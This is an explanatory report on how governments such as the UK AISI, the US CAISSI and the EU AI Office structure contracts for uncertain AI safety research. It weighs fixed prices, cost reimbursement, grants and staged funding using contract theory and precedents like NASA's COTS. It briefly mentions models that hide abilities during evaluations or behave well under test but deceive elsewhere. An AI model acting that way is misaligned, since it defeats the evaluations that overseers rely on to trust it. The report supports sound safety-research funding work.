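# Contract structures for government procurement of uncertain AI safety research

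## What governments are buying and the ways they can pay

Governments now pay outside organisations for AI safety research, which is work to find, explain or prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The buyers include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests the most capable "frontier" models and funds safety research; CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, called CAISI until autumn 2026; and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. Universities, companies and nonprofits do the work, and some supply more than one government. For example, SecureBio (2026), which assesses biological threats, announced that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations. It had already won a similar contract from the US centre.

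A contract settles who pays for what before the work starts. This is easy for office furniture, but a buyer of safety research has to choose the terms before anyone knows whether the work will be easy, hard or impossible. *Part 35* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US rulebook for federal contracts, says that buyers of research in general usually cannot describe the methods precisely in advance, and that some technical approaches offer "little or no early assurance of full success". The buyer therefore has to decide early, with little information, who loses money if the work runs over budget and who keeps the savings if it comes in under.

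### Three kinds of work

The purchases fall into three groups, which differ in whether the buyer can specify the output beforehand and whether the buyer can check it afterwards.

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for abilities or behavior that bear on serious harm. One example is DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for judging a model's risk in chemistry. The company Scale published it in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A buyer can specify the subject, the number of tasks, the models to test and the report date in advance. It can also check much of what arrives by running the test again or asking chemists whether the marked answers are right. The meaning of a low score is harder to check, because the model may lack the dangerous ability or the testers may have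 failed to draw it out.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A buyer can specify the model and the behaviour, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, but not the explanation, which the researchers are hired to find. There may be no explanation simple enough for a person to use. Someone else with access to the model can partly check a claim that a certain pattern of internal activity causes the behaviour, by suppressing the pattern and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. If it does, the pattern matters, but the researchers may not have found the whole cause, and their explanation may not hold for the next model.

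Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, does worst on both counts. The goal is easy to state ("a model that does not deceive its users"), but nobody can yet turn it into a specification with an acceptance test, because a model that behaves well under test may behave differently elsewhere. Some parts of the work are easier to specify, such as a mathematical proof or a measured reduction in one specific kind of bad behaviour. Paying only for those parts will produce more of them, but they may not be what the buyer needs.

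The groups overlap in practice. Evaluating whether a model hides its abilities may require interpretability research before anyone can trust the score, so a contract for "an evaluation" can include a research problem that neither side has priced.

### Ways of paying

Under a **fixed-price contract**, the buyer pays an agreed sum, and the supplier bears any extra cost and keeps any saving. Suppliers therefore ask for more money when the work looks risky, so the buyer pays for bad surprises in advance, whether or not they happen. But a small nonprofit that cannot absorb a large loss will stop work or fold, and the buyer will have lost time and have no result.

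Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul* (the current rewrite of the US procurement rules) defines a "firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort" contract, in which the government pays a set amount for a set quantity of work over a set period. The product is usually a report. The supplier is paid for doing the work, whatever the report contains, so the government carries the risk that the work produces nothing useful.

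Under a **cost-reimbursement contract**, the buyer pays the supplier's allowable costs (those the rules permit it to charge), usually with a fee and up to a ceiling. The buyer bears unexpected costs until spending reaches the ceiling. It must then either add money or stop with the work unfinished, and a supplier that continues without approval does so at its own risk. Part 16 describes two forms of this contract with a fixed fee. In the "completion" form, the supplier normally has to deliver a defined end product to earn the whole fee, and the government can cover extra costs without raising the fee. In the "term" form, the supplier has to work at an agreed level for a set time, and it earns the fee if the government finds its performance satisfactory.

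An **incentive contract** falls between these. The buyer and supplier split any difference between the actual and target cost in agreed proportions.

A **grant** is money given to support research without requiring a product in return. The funder bears the risk that nothing useful comes out. But the grant does not normally grow if the work proves harder than expected, so the researcher then does less of it or looks for money elsewhere. UK AISI's Alignment Project uses grants to fund outside alignment research.

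**Milestone payments** are made when the supplier shows that it has completed a defined step. Several of the other contract forms can include them. The supplier bears any cost overrun on the step it is working on, while the buyer loses what it has already paid if a later step fails. The division of risk therefore depends on where the steps fall. For example, a contract that pays 80% of the money for a design document and a literature review leaves most of the risk of failure with the buyer.

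A **staged contract** funds one phase at a time and lets the buyer stop between phases, whereas milestones only set when money moves within a project that both sides have agreed to finish. If a project has three phases of £2m each and the first shows that the approach cannot work, the buyer loses £2m instead of £6m, and the supplier loses the work it had hoped to do next. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, often starts several teams on a programme and advances only some of them to the next phase, which it calls a "down-select". Stopping can harm people who did nothing wrong, so when a university's project ends early, DARPA may go on paying the affected doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for up to two semesters.

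A **prize** is a reward for whoever first, or best, meets a published goal. Entrants cover their own costs whether or not they win, and the funder pays nothing if nobody succeeds. The funder's main risk is that the problem turns out to be easy and it pays far more than the work cost.

An **advance market commitment** is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. As with a prize, the developer bears the risk that the research fails, but it is paid through sales. For example, a government might promise to buy 500 audits of AI models at £20,000 each, using a method that does not yet exist. This reduces the developer's risk of having no buyers if the method works, but leaves the larger risk that it can't be made to work.

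### Sharing an overrun

A single formula covers the fixed price, full reimbursement and everything between them:

payment = target fee + target cost + b × (actual cost − target cost)

The letter b is the buyer's share of any difference between actual and target cost, normally between 0 and 1. When b = 0, the last term is zero and the buyer pays the target cost plus the target fee whatever the actual cost, which is a fixed price. When b = 1, the target cost cancels out and the buyer pays the actual cost plus the target fee, which is full reimbursement with a fixed fee.

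For example, an interpretability project might have a target cost of £4m and a target fee of £0.4m, but prove harder than expected and cost £6m, an overrun of £2m. With b = 0.5, the buyer pays £0.4m + £4m + 0.5 × £2m = £5.4m. The supplier loses £0.6m because its £1m share of the overrun exceeds its £0.4m fee. With b = 0, the buyer would pay £4.4m and the supplier would lose £1.6m. With b = 1, the buyer would pay £6.4m and the supplier would keep its full £0.4m fee.

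The supplier earns a larger fee if the project costs less than the target. At b = 0.5, if the project had cost only £3m, the buyer would have paid £3.9m and the supplier would have earned £0.9m, more than double its target fee.

In practice, a US fixed-price incentive contract also has a price ceiling, and the supplier pays all costs above it. With a ceiling of £5m, the supplier in the example would lose £1m instead of £0.6m. US law forbids contracts in which the fee is a percentage of whatever the supplier spends, because the supplier would profit from waste. If the fee is 10% of actual cost, b = 1.1 in the formula, so the supplier receives £1.10 for each extra pound it spends.

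The formula divides the cost of the research whether or not it succeeds. A buyer who wants to pay for success has to add a term for performance, which requires something measurable. The examples in Part 16 are a missile's range and an aircraft's speed, and safety research has few measures as reliable as those.

### What the buyer cannot see

The supplier usually knows more than the buyer, so the choice of b depends not only on who can better afford a loss. Economists distinguish two versions of this problem and add a third idea about what the parties can prove.

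**Moral hazard** arises when the buyer can't see the supplier's effort, so the supplier can shirk. For example, a government might hire a firm to "red-team" a model, that is, to attack it in search of dangerous behaviour, and the firm might report that it found nothing. The model may be safe, or the firm may have spent two weeks on an eight-week job. Most of the results a buyer hopes for are ones a supplier could also report after doing little work.

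The share b affects the supplier's incentives. At b = 1, the supplier gains nothing by keeping costs down and may keep junior staff on the project until the money runs out. At b = 0, which is a fixed price, it keeps every pound it saves, so it has a reason to work efficiently but also a reason to search less hard. A fixed price therefore controls the moral hazard over cost but can worsen the moral hazard over quality, which is likely to matter more in red-teaming.

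**Adverse selection** arises when the supplier knows something about its costs or ability that the buyer does not. Suppose a government offers £4m for a tool that detects deception from a model's internal activity. One laboratory has privately run the early experiments and knows it can finish for £1m. Another knows from its own failures that the true cost is nearer £8m. The first accepts and keeps the difference, while the second stays away, so the government never gets the information that would have helped it most. Reimbursing costs would avoid overpaying the first laboratory, but it would also attract teams with little ability, because they would recover their costs too. One remedy from contract theory is to offer bidders a choice of terms, so that a supplier confident of low costs reveals this by accepting a smaller b in return for a larger fee.

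An outcome is **verifiable** if the parties can check it well enough for payment to depend on it. Persuading the buyer is not enough. An expert in the funding agency may leave a meeting convinced that a team has made real progress on alignment, yet have nothing to show an auditor or a court if the team disputes a refusal to pay. Some of UK AISI's work is easier to verify. *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), a tender for chemical and biological evaluations published through AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), included support for calibrating automated graders, which are programs that mark a model's answers. A contract for such work could require the grader to agree with human experts on 90% of a hidden set of answers, but no comparable clause exists for the claim that a training method makes a model honest.

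US rules offer a partial solution for work too uncertain for objective targets, called the award fee. A government board periodically assesses the supplier's performance against criteria in a plan and makes a recommendation, and a designated official then decides how much of an extra fee the supplier has earned. Under Part 16, the government alone makes this decision, and it cannot pay any award fee if overall performance is below satisfactory. The buyer can therefore reward quality that it recognises but could not have defined in advance. However, suppliers have to trust the board and the official, and both have to be able to recognise good safety research.

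### Legal routes

The law narrows the choice of payment, and it does so differently in each place.

In the United States, the type of agreement depends first on what the money is for. Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, an agency uses a procurement contract when the main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. When the main aim is to support a recipient's work for a public purpose, the agency uses a grant if it doesn't expect to be substantially involved and a cooperative agreement if it does. DARPA usually uses cooperative agreements for this kind of research support. A test that CAISI will run on new models looks like procurement, while a university's theoretical work on alignment looks like a grant. Many projects could fit either category, and the statute lets an agency use a procurement contract in a particular case if it decides that one is appropriate.

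Once the agency has chosen procurement, the FAR applies, and its text is changing. Under the codified *Part 35*, cost reimbursement is usually appropriate for research because agencies lack precise specifications and reliable cost estimates. Part 35 of the *FAR Overhaul* drops that passage. Part 16 of the Overhaul makes fixed prices the default. Following an executive order of April 2026, it also requires the head of an agency to approve large contracts of other kinds, which at most civilian agencies means those of $10m or more. Research contracts are exempt from that approval, but officials must still explain in writing why they chose cost reimbursement. For research, they generally have to explain choosing a firm fixed price too, though they don't for most other fixed-price purchases.

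Part 16 bars cost reimbursement for commercial products and services. An official can use the full range of contracts for a safety evaluation classed as research, but cannot use cost reimbursement after deciding that evaluation firms already sell such tests commercially. As more companies offer standard evaluations, more of this work may count as commercial.

Other transactions are US government agreements for research and prototypes that are exempt from most federal procurement rules. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that the Defense Department's commitments under its prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8bn in fiscal 2016 to over $18bn in fiscal 2024. Officials can write the terms from scratch, which helps attract companies that lack the accounting systems federal contracts require. GAO also warned of weaker oversight of suppliers' costs,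 and found that the department could not say how many prototypes had led to production contracts. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) notes that the department's existing powers require a research or prototype project. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that the usual statutory process for contract disputes does not apply, so the parties can terminate or seek a remedy only if they negotiated those rights, which deserve as much attention as the price when the research may fail.

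In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 exempts research and development services from its main competition rules. Under the government's *Guidance* on exempted contracts (2025), the services must be for the public benefit and consist of fundamental research, applied research, experimental development or the making and testing of prototypes, stopping short of commercial production. The contract must include no goods or works. DSIT used the exemption in 2026 for its *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, which concerns education rather than safety. The department planned up to eight research contracts and left the supply of finished tools to separate purchases. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled on DARPA, has more freedom because the *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) lists it as an excluded authority.

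EU institutions often divide a large tender into lots, each of which can go to a different supplier. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender for technical assistance on AI safety has five lots for particular risks and a sixth for shared evaluation software. The tender is worth €9.08m, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Lots let a specialist in biology bid without needing expertise in cyberattacks. Dividing a tender this way does not by itself determine who pays if the work in one lot proves harder than the Commission expected.

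### Five positions

Given these tools, a government could follow any of five broad approaches. It could define the result it wants, pay a fixed price for it and leave the supplier to bear the cost of producing it. It could accept that nobody can define a research result in advance, pay capable people for their effort and let them decide how to pursue the problem. It could give the money to programme managers, technical experts inside the funding agency who choose projects and redirect or end them as evidence comes in. It could announce a prize or a promise to buy, and let anyone who thinks they can succeed try at their own expense. Or it could hire researchers and do the work itself, on the view that a buyer without in-house expertise cannot write a good contract or judge what it receives.

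## The case for a fixed price paid on results

Under this approach, a government describes the result it wants, such as 300 chemistry test questions that experts have checked, and pays an agreed price when the supplier delivers it. The supplier decides how to do the work. If it can do the job with half the staff, it keeps the money it saves, so it has a strong reason to look for cheaper methods. Before it signs, the government knows the most it can owe. If the supplier fails, the loss falls on its owners or donors, who chose to take the job, rather than on taxpayers.

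A fixed price also deters laboratories that doubt they can deliver, whereas reimbursement would attract them. If nobody bids, that suggests to the government, before it spends any money, that laboratories doubt they can do the work, although the price may simply have been too low. A fixed-price, level-of-effort contract lacks these advantages because it pays the supplier for hours worked rather than for results.

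### The economics of cost incentives

The economists Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, worked out how strongly a government should reward suppliers for saving money, and they extended the analysis in a 1993 book. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave a simplified version in *Jean Tirole* (2014), its background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize. In the model, a supplier's cost is

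C = β − e

where β is what the job would cost that supplier if it made no special effort, and e is the amount it saves through effort. The supplier knows both numbers, but the government sees only C. It can't tell a capable supplier that has been lazy from a less capable one that has worked hard. Effort costs the managers something that never appears in the accounts, and each further pound is harder to save than the last.

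Suppose a job would cost one supplier £5m without effort and another £6m, and the government thinks it is equally likely to be dealing with either. Each supplier could save £1m through effort that its managers would want £0.25m to make, and another £1m through extra effort that they would want a further £0.75m to make. Both savings are worth making, because they total £2m and the managers would want only £1m for the effort.

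Whether the supplier makes the two £1m savings depends on b, the buyer's share of any difference between actual and target cost. Under full reimbursement (b = 1), the supplier keeps nothing it saves, so it makes no effort. At b = 0.5, it keeps £0.5m of each saving, so it makes the first, which takes £0.25m of effort, but not the second, which takes £0.75m. Under a fixed price (b = 0), it keeps the full £1m from each and makes both. In general, a supplier keeps cutting costs until saving one more pound takes 1 − b pounds of effort.

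The drawback is the profit that a fixed price leaves to low-cost suppliers. The government has to offer £5m to be sure that either supplier will accept, because the high-cost supplier will spend £4m and put in £1m of effort. The low-cost supplier would spend £3m and put in £1m of effort, so it would gain £1m. Economists call this £1m an information rent, because the supplier earns it only by knowing more about its costs than the buyer does. The rent equals 1 − b times the supplier's cost advantage, so it falls to £0.5m at b = 0.5 and disappears under full reimbursement. Laffont and Tirole count it as a loss because raising £1 through taxes distorts the economy and so costs society more than £1.

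The government can do better by offering a choice of contracts. In this example, it could offer either a fixed price of £4.5m or an incentive contract with a target cost of £5m, a target fee of £0.25m and b = 0.5. The high-cost supplier would choose the incentive contract, because it would break even on that and lose £0.5m on the fixed price. The low-cost supplier would make £0.5m on either, so raising the fixed price by a pound would be enough to make it choose the fixed price. The government can then infer each supplier's costs from its choice, without relying on what the supplier says.

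| What the government offers | Payment to low-cost supplier | Payment to high-cost supplier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement | £5m | £6m | £5.5m |
| One fixed price | £5m | £5m | £5m |
| Choice of two contracts | £4.5m | £5.25m | £4.875m |

Offering a choice of contracts saves little over a single fixed price here, but the saving grows with the government's uncertainty. If the high-cost supplier's starting cost were £7m, a single fixed price would have to be £6m, while a choice between a £4m fixed price and full reimbursement would cost £5.5m on average.

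Laffont and Tirole proved that when suppliers' costs can fall anywhere in a range, rather than at one of two levels, only the supplier with the lowest costs should get a fixed price. The others should get some reimbursement, and more of it the higher their costs. This supports strong incentives for capable suppliers, but not fixed prices for all of them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 2003 result by Rogerson that, under fairly simple assumptions, a choice between just one fixed-price and one cost-reimbursement contract achieves at least three quarters of the social gain from the ideal menu of contracts.

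Competition strengthens the case for fixed prices. *Bidding for Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1986) studied firms that submit sealed bids for a government job and then choose how hard to work. It found that the best cost-sharing contract never reimburses all of the firm's costs. It may be a fixed price, but it usually reimburses part of the costs. Under full reimbursement, a bidder's costs don't affect its profit, so the government can't use the bids to find the cheapest firm. Partial reimbursement can still help. It narrows the gap between strong and weak bidders, which forces the strong ones to bid lower, and it protects firms that can't afford a large loss. A companion paper, *Competition for Agency Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1987), found that abler suppliers should keep a larger share of what they add.

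Fixed prices also remove a reason for suppliers to inflate their costs. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, modelled suppliers that can do this to claim more money. When audits are expensive, the best scheme pays low-cost firms a fixed price, and they don't inflate their costs. High-cost firms still inflate theirs because they are reimbursed for some of them.

Two assumptions make these results less useful for safety research. One is that, in Laffont and Tirole's model, the supplier cares only about its average profit. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues explain in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (1987) that cost surprises then change very little, because overruns and savings cancel out in the expected payment. A nonprofit that could close after one large overrun can't ignore that risk. The other assumption is that the work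 can be done. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), Laffont and Tirole describe a valuable project that the supplier "must" carry out, and the only unknown is what it will cost. This is reasonable for writing test questions, but not for finding out whether anyone can detect deception from a model's internal activity.

### NASA's cargo programme

The best precedent for fixed prices is Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), a programme in which NASA paid private companies to develop rockets and spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA invited proposals in January 2006 and used Space Act Agreements, its version of other transactions, to pay fixed sums as each company completed agreed milestones. The companies had to put in their own money and cover any overruns.

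*An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, by NASA cost analyst Zapata, breaks down who paid for the development. SpaceX received $396m from NASA and invested $454m of its own. Orbital, the other company that finished, received $350m and invested $590m. A third company, Rocketplane Kistler, did not get past the early stages, and NASA ended its agreement in 2007. By then NASA had spent about $39m on it in 2017 dollars, or 4% of the programme's cost to the agency. Paying by milestone kept this loss small, and Zapata treats it as a normal cost of funding several companies, since an agency should expect some to drop out.

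NASA originally set aside $500m for the whole programme and eventually spent about $800m, even though the payments were fixed. A fixed price limits what the government owes under an agreement, but the government can still agree to spend more.

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used the agency's standard cost model to estimate what the new Falcon 9 rocket would have cost under different types of programme and contract. The first estimates were $3,977m for a traditional NASA programme and $1,695m for a more commercial one. After visiting SpaceX and correcting the inputs, staff ran the model again and got $1,383m under a cost-plus-fee contract and $443m under a fixed price. SpaceX said it had spent about $300m, plus $90m on the smaller Falcon 1 rocket that contributed to the design, and NASA verified these costs.

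Zapata compares the actual cost with the $3,977m estimate and puts the saving at about tenfold. The gain from the contract itself looks much smaller in the revised figures. The $443m fixed-price estimate leaves out the supplier's fee, programme support and contingency money, which make up $483m of the cost-plus estimate. Without them, the cost-plus estimate falls to $900m, about twice the fixed-price one. Even that difference comes from settings that NASA's staff chose. They assumed stable requirements, an efficient team and no government oversight for the fixed-price project but not for the cost-plus one, so the model can't show that a fixed price makes a team efficient.

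The low actual cost is still striking, but NASA could not say exactly what caused it. SpaceX credited a small workforce, little infrastructure and doing most of the work itself. It estimated that each dollar sent to a subcontractor really cost $3 to $5. A company could make these choices under any contract, but it has a better reason to when it keeps the savings, and SpaceX also had hundreds of millions of dollars of its own at stake.

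The programme delivered what NASA wanted. Zapata found that by mid-2017 the two companies were carrying cargo for roughly $89,000 to $135,000 a kilogram, compared with about $272,000 on the Space Shuttle. These figures include failed launches, for which NASA still paid nearly the full price. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry group, counts 55 commercial resupply missions to the station. But a supplier's lower costs do not always lower the government's prices. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes research by Kim, who found that NASA's payments to launch providers had risen about 4% a year.

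COTS resembles some kinds of safety research much more than others. Rockets had carried cargo into orbit for decades, so the doubt was whether a new company could do it cheaply. NASA could easily check whether the cargo had reached the station, and the requirement stayed much the same from year to year. SpaceX could also sell Falcon 9 launches to other customers, which made its $454m investment worthwhile.

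A standard safety evaluation shares several of these features. Test developers know how to write one, the buyer can rerun it, and AI companies may want it too. Alignment research has hardly any of these features. A laboratory that spent its own money on a method for keeping models honest would have few customers, and it could not show that the method worked as clearly as a company can show that its spacecraft has docked. Interpretability research falls between the two, since AI companies have their own uses for it but nobody knows in advance whether an explanation exists. Even in ordinary engineering, COTS succeeded but several other fixed-price development programmes have gone badly.

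### How governments buy evaluations now

If fixed prices suit any safety work, they should suit evaluations. But governments have published few payment terms for evaluations, and in the clearest example the government pays for time rather than results.

The European Commission's €9.08m tender covers five areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. In each area, suppliers hold workshops to work out how harm could happen, build private evaluation tools, bring in public ones, write a standard procedure for assessing risk and brief the AI Office on new developments. They also do work on demand, such as red-teaming and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI model's help. A sixth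 lot covers software and cloud support for running tests on AI agents.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, won the first of these lots. Its other members are SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones where the Commission has gaps. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) that it had won the sociotechnical lot with partners including TNO and Algorithm Audit, and would work on it until the end of 2028.

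The Commission's tender notice contains no payment terms, so it can't be counted as a fixed-price purchase. Its tasks also call for different terms. SecureBio has already built its virology test and can predict what adapting it will cost, so the Commission could buy that work for a fixed sum. It could buy a risk model or a reporting template the same way. Neither side can know in 2026 how many red-teaming exercises the Commission will want in 2028, so the most they could fix in advance is a price for each exercise.

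In 2025 CAISSI, then called CAISI, arranged to buy chemical and biological evaluations through a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for future orders without committing the government to place any. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for bids to provide help "on an as needed basis" in *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). In August 2025 NIST chose five suppliers: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreement has a $3m ceiling and lasts a year, with options for four more. Signature Science (2025) offers red-teaming and laboratory studies of whether a model helps a novice do expert work. SecureBio received an order for $331,800 that October, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*.

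NIST did not publish how it prices these orders. It classed the services as commercial, which rules out cost reimbursement but doesn't guarantee a fixed price for results. In September 2025 NIST placed another order, also classed as commercial, for a set of tasks to test the cyber abilities of frontier models. HigherGov (2025), which tracks federal contracts, lists the pricing as "Labor Hours". This means the government pays an hourly rate up to a limit, so if the tasks prove harder to write than expected, the government gets fewer of them or has to add money. The supplier, Analygence, can earn up to about $2.1m over a year and faced only one rival bid.

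Recent US reforms favour fixed prices, but less so for research, which is exempt from the new approvals for large contracts without fixed prices. The chemical and biological tender was instead subject to an executive order from the Trump administration's 2025 cost-cutting drive. NIST warned bidders that it still needed approvals under that order and could cancel the purchase without covering their costs. Those approvals apply to purchases in general and don't favour one kind of contract over another.

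The pressure towards fixed prices could still grow as the US centre buys more tests that officials class as commercial. Its testing plans, listed in a request for possible suppliers (NIST, 2025), range from fraud and software engineering to deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A supplier could confidently quote a price for a set of software tasks, but would find it harder to do so for a convincing test of whether a model deceives people.

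Britain's purchase was larger and attracted more competition. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) announced a £5m contract between UK AISI's parent department and Rethink Priorities UK. The department received 18 tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. It gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. If it scored price in proportion to the lowest bid, a common method, a bidder charging twice the lowest price would lose only 10 marks out of 100, which it could make up by scoring 80% for quality against the lowest bidder's 65%. The low weight on price suggests that officials expected the results to differ considerably between acceptable bids.

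The department first estimated the contract at £2.5m and awarded it at £5m. Both figures date from before the work began, so the increase is not an overrun. The department may have decided to buy more, or underestimated what good work would cost. It did not publish whether it pays for results, time or expenses. In a much smaller purchase, a review of UK AISI's methods for assessing risk, DSIT received offers ranging only from £63,543 to £64,000. The bidders probably knew the budget and competed on how much they would do for it. If so, the price was fixed in a sense, but the buyer chose it and competition did not drive it down.

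### Meeting the specification and no more

The main objection to fixed prices is that the supplier has no reason to do anything the contract leaves out. If the contract asks for 300 chemistry questions, the supplier can write 300 easy ones. It may also game the measure the buyer uses to judge success.

Laffont and Tirole show that when a contract can't specify quality, the government has to use the share b both to keep costs down and to protect quality, and these aims conflict. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that how much of the cost to reimburse depends on when buyers can judge quality. If they can judge it only after buying, a government that cares a lot about quality should reimburse more. If they can judge it beforehand, good suppliers sell more, so the government can reward quality through sales and keep strong incentives to cut costs. An existing benchmark is close to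 the second case, because CAISSI can try it on a few models before ordering more. Red-teaming is worse than the first case, because the buyer may never learn what the team missed.

More bidders can make the problem worse. The theoretical paper *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard* shows that firms may bid low to win and then cut back on the work, so a government can sometimes gain by limiting competition. UK AISI gave price a low weight, which reduces this danger because a very low bid earned few extra marks.

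Supporters of fixed prices can reply that governments can buy the research in stages. CAISSI can give one supplier an order worth a few hundred thousand dollars, examine the result and, if the work was poor, send the next order to one of the other four. It risks only the price of one order, and the supplier has a reputation to protect. This works only if the government can recognise poor work before it orders again, and if future orders are worth more to the supplier than cutting corners now. If the five suppliers share the $3m ceiling equally over five years, each will earn an average of only $120,000 a year. Losing that income would matter little to a company the size of Deloitte, though it may matter more to SecureBio, which also needs to impress other governments.

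Repeat orders also weaken the incentive to save money. A supplier that fills its first order cheaply reveals that its costs are low, and the government may offer it a lower price next time. Laffont and Tirole call this the ratchet effect. They proved that when the buyer can't commit to future terms, no first-period contract will get every supplier to reveal its true costs. They mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. Comparing several suppliers' prices makes it harder for any one of them to hide low costs. The government could also agree prices for later years at the start, but AI models change so quickly that neither side may know which tests it is pricing.

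## The case for paying for effort and leaving researchers free

A fixed price works only if the buyer can describe what it wants. Supporters of paying for effort argue that nobody can do this for a discovery, because an exact description would require the knowledge that the research is supposed to produce. They think a funder should choose able people, pay their costs, let them change direction and accept that many projects will fail, because the few that succeed may be worth far more than the failures cost.

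A favourite example is Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, who asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought it was almost certain to fail. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. It worked within four years and earned him a share of a Nobel prize in 2007. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, point out that his case may be unusual. Capecchi expected the NIH to cut off his funding if the third project failed, and most researchers in that position would probably have chosen the safe projects.

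### Why a funder might reward late success and ignore early failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out how to pay someone to try a new method when the funder can't see which method they are using. In the model, the work lasts two periods, and each ends in success or failure. In each period the researcher can idle, use a known method or try a new one. The known method succeeds with probability p₁. The new method's probability, p₂, is uncertain, but

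E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success]

where E means the expected value. The new method looks worse than the known one at the start, but better once it has worked.

Suppose the known method works half the time, while a new one has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. Over two periods, a researcher who uses only the known method can expect one success. One who tries the new method first, and switches to the known one if it fails, can expect 1.1 successes: 0.4 in the first period and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 in the second. If each success is worth £1m to the funder, trying the new method first is worth an extra £100,000 on average.

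The researcher may still prefer the known method because it is easier. Suppose that, for the researcher, the effort of working for one period is equivalent to losing £20,000 with the known method and £30,000 with the new one, and that idling never produces a success. The table shows the researcher's average gain under two ways of paying, after subtracting these amounts for effort.

| Payment | Known method twice | New method first | Idle, then known method |
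|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 for each success | £60,000 | £56,000 | £30,000 |
| £200,000 for success in the second period only | £60,000 | £86,000 | £80,000 |

Ordinary performance pay leads the researcher to stick with the known method. Paying only in the second period makes the new method the researcher's best choice, because an early failure no longer reduces their pay and an early success makes the later bonus certain. The funder pays £40,000 more on average (£140,000 instead of £100,000) but gets £100,000 of extra value.

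The cheapest scheme in Manso's model bases pay on the order of successes and failures. In this example it pays £105,000 for two successes, £40,000 for a failure followed by a success, and nothing for a success followed by a failure. It costs the funder £54,000 on average, just enough to cover the researcher's effort. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best scheme can include a bonus for early failure, because failing early is then good evidence that the researcher tried the method.

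The funder has to commit to these terms at the start. In the example, no pair of one-period contracts would persuade the researcher to try the new method. A bonus for success in the first period would favour the known method, which is easier and more likely to work, and a bonus for failure would favour idling. This is a problem for the advice to buy research one small order at a time, although that advice works well for test questions. A threat to end the work after an early failure discourages idling but also makes the known method more attractive.

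Manso's model gives grants only partial support. The model supports tolerating early failure and rewarding later success, whereas a simple grant pays the same either way. Grant-makers can reply that the reward comes from outside the grant, through reputation, better jobs and the next award. But that works only if other people can recognise success, and Manso's model assumes that everyone can. An older argument by Holmström, which Manso also describes, does not need that assumption. It holds that measures of innovative work are unreliable, so a funder should make pay depend on them less.

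### Biologists with more freedom

Azoulay and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit, appoints scientists for five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds people rather than projects, so scientists can drop an idea that isn't working. The first review is lenient, and the second depends much more on results. Those who aren't renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other support. The NIH's standard grant lasts three to five years and funds a project with defined deliverables. NIH reviewers are less forgiving of failure at renewal.

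The study compared Howard Hughes scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Howard Hughes chooses scientists who are already outstanding, so a comparison with average scientists would be misleading. The study gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists on factors known to affect selection, and looked at how each group's work changed over time.

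The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment, after adjusting for age. If Howard Hughes had simply picked better scientists, those scientists should have had fewer flops, so the result suggests they were taking more risks. The keywords on their papers also became more novel.

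The study could adjust only for differences that appear in the data, and Howard Hughes may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. Its appointments also bring money and prestige, and prestige alone can attract citations. Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these effects from those of freedom, but they could not do so completely without random assignment.

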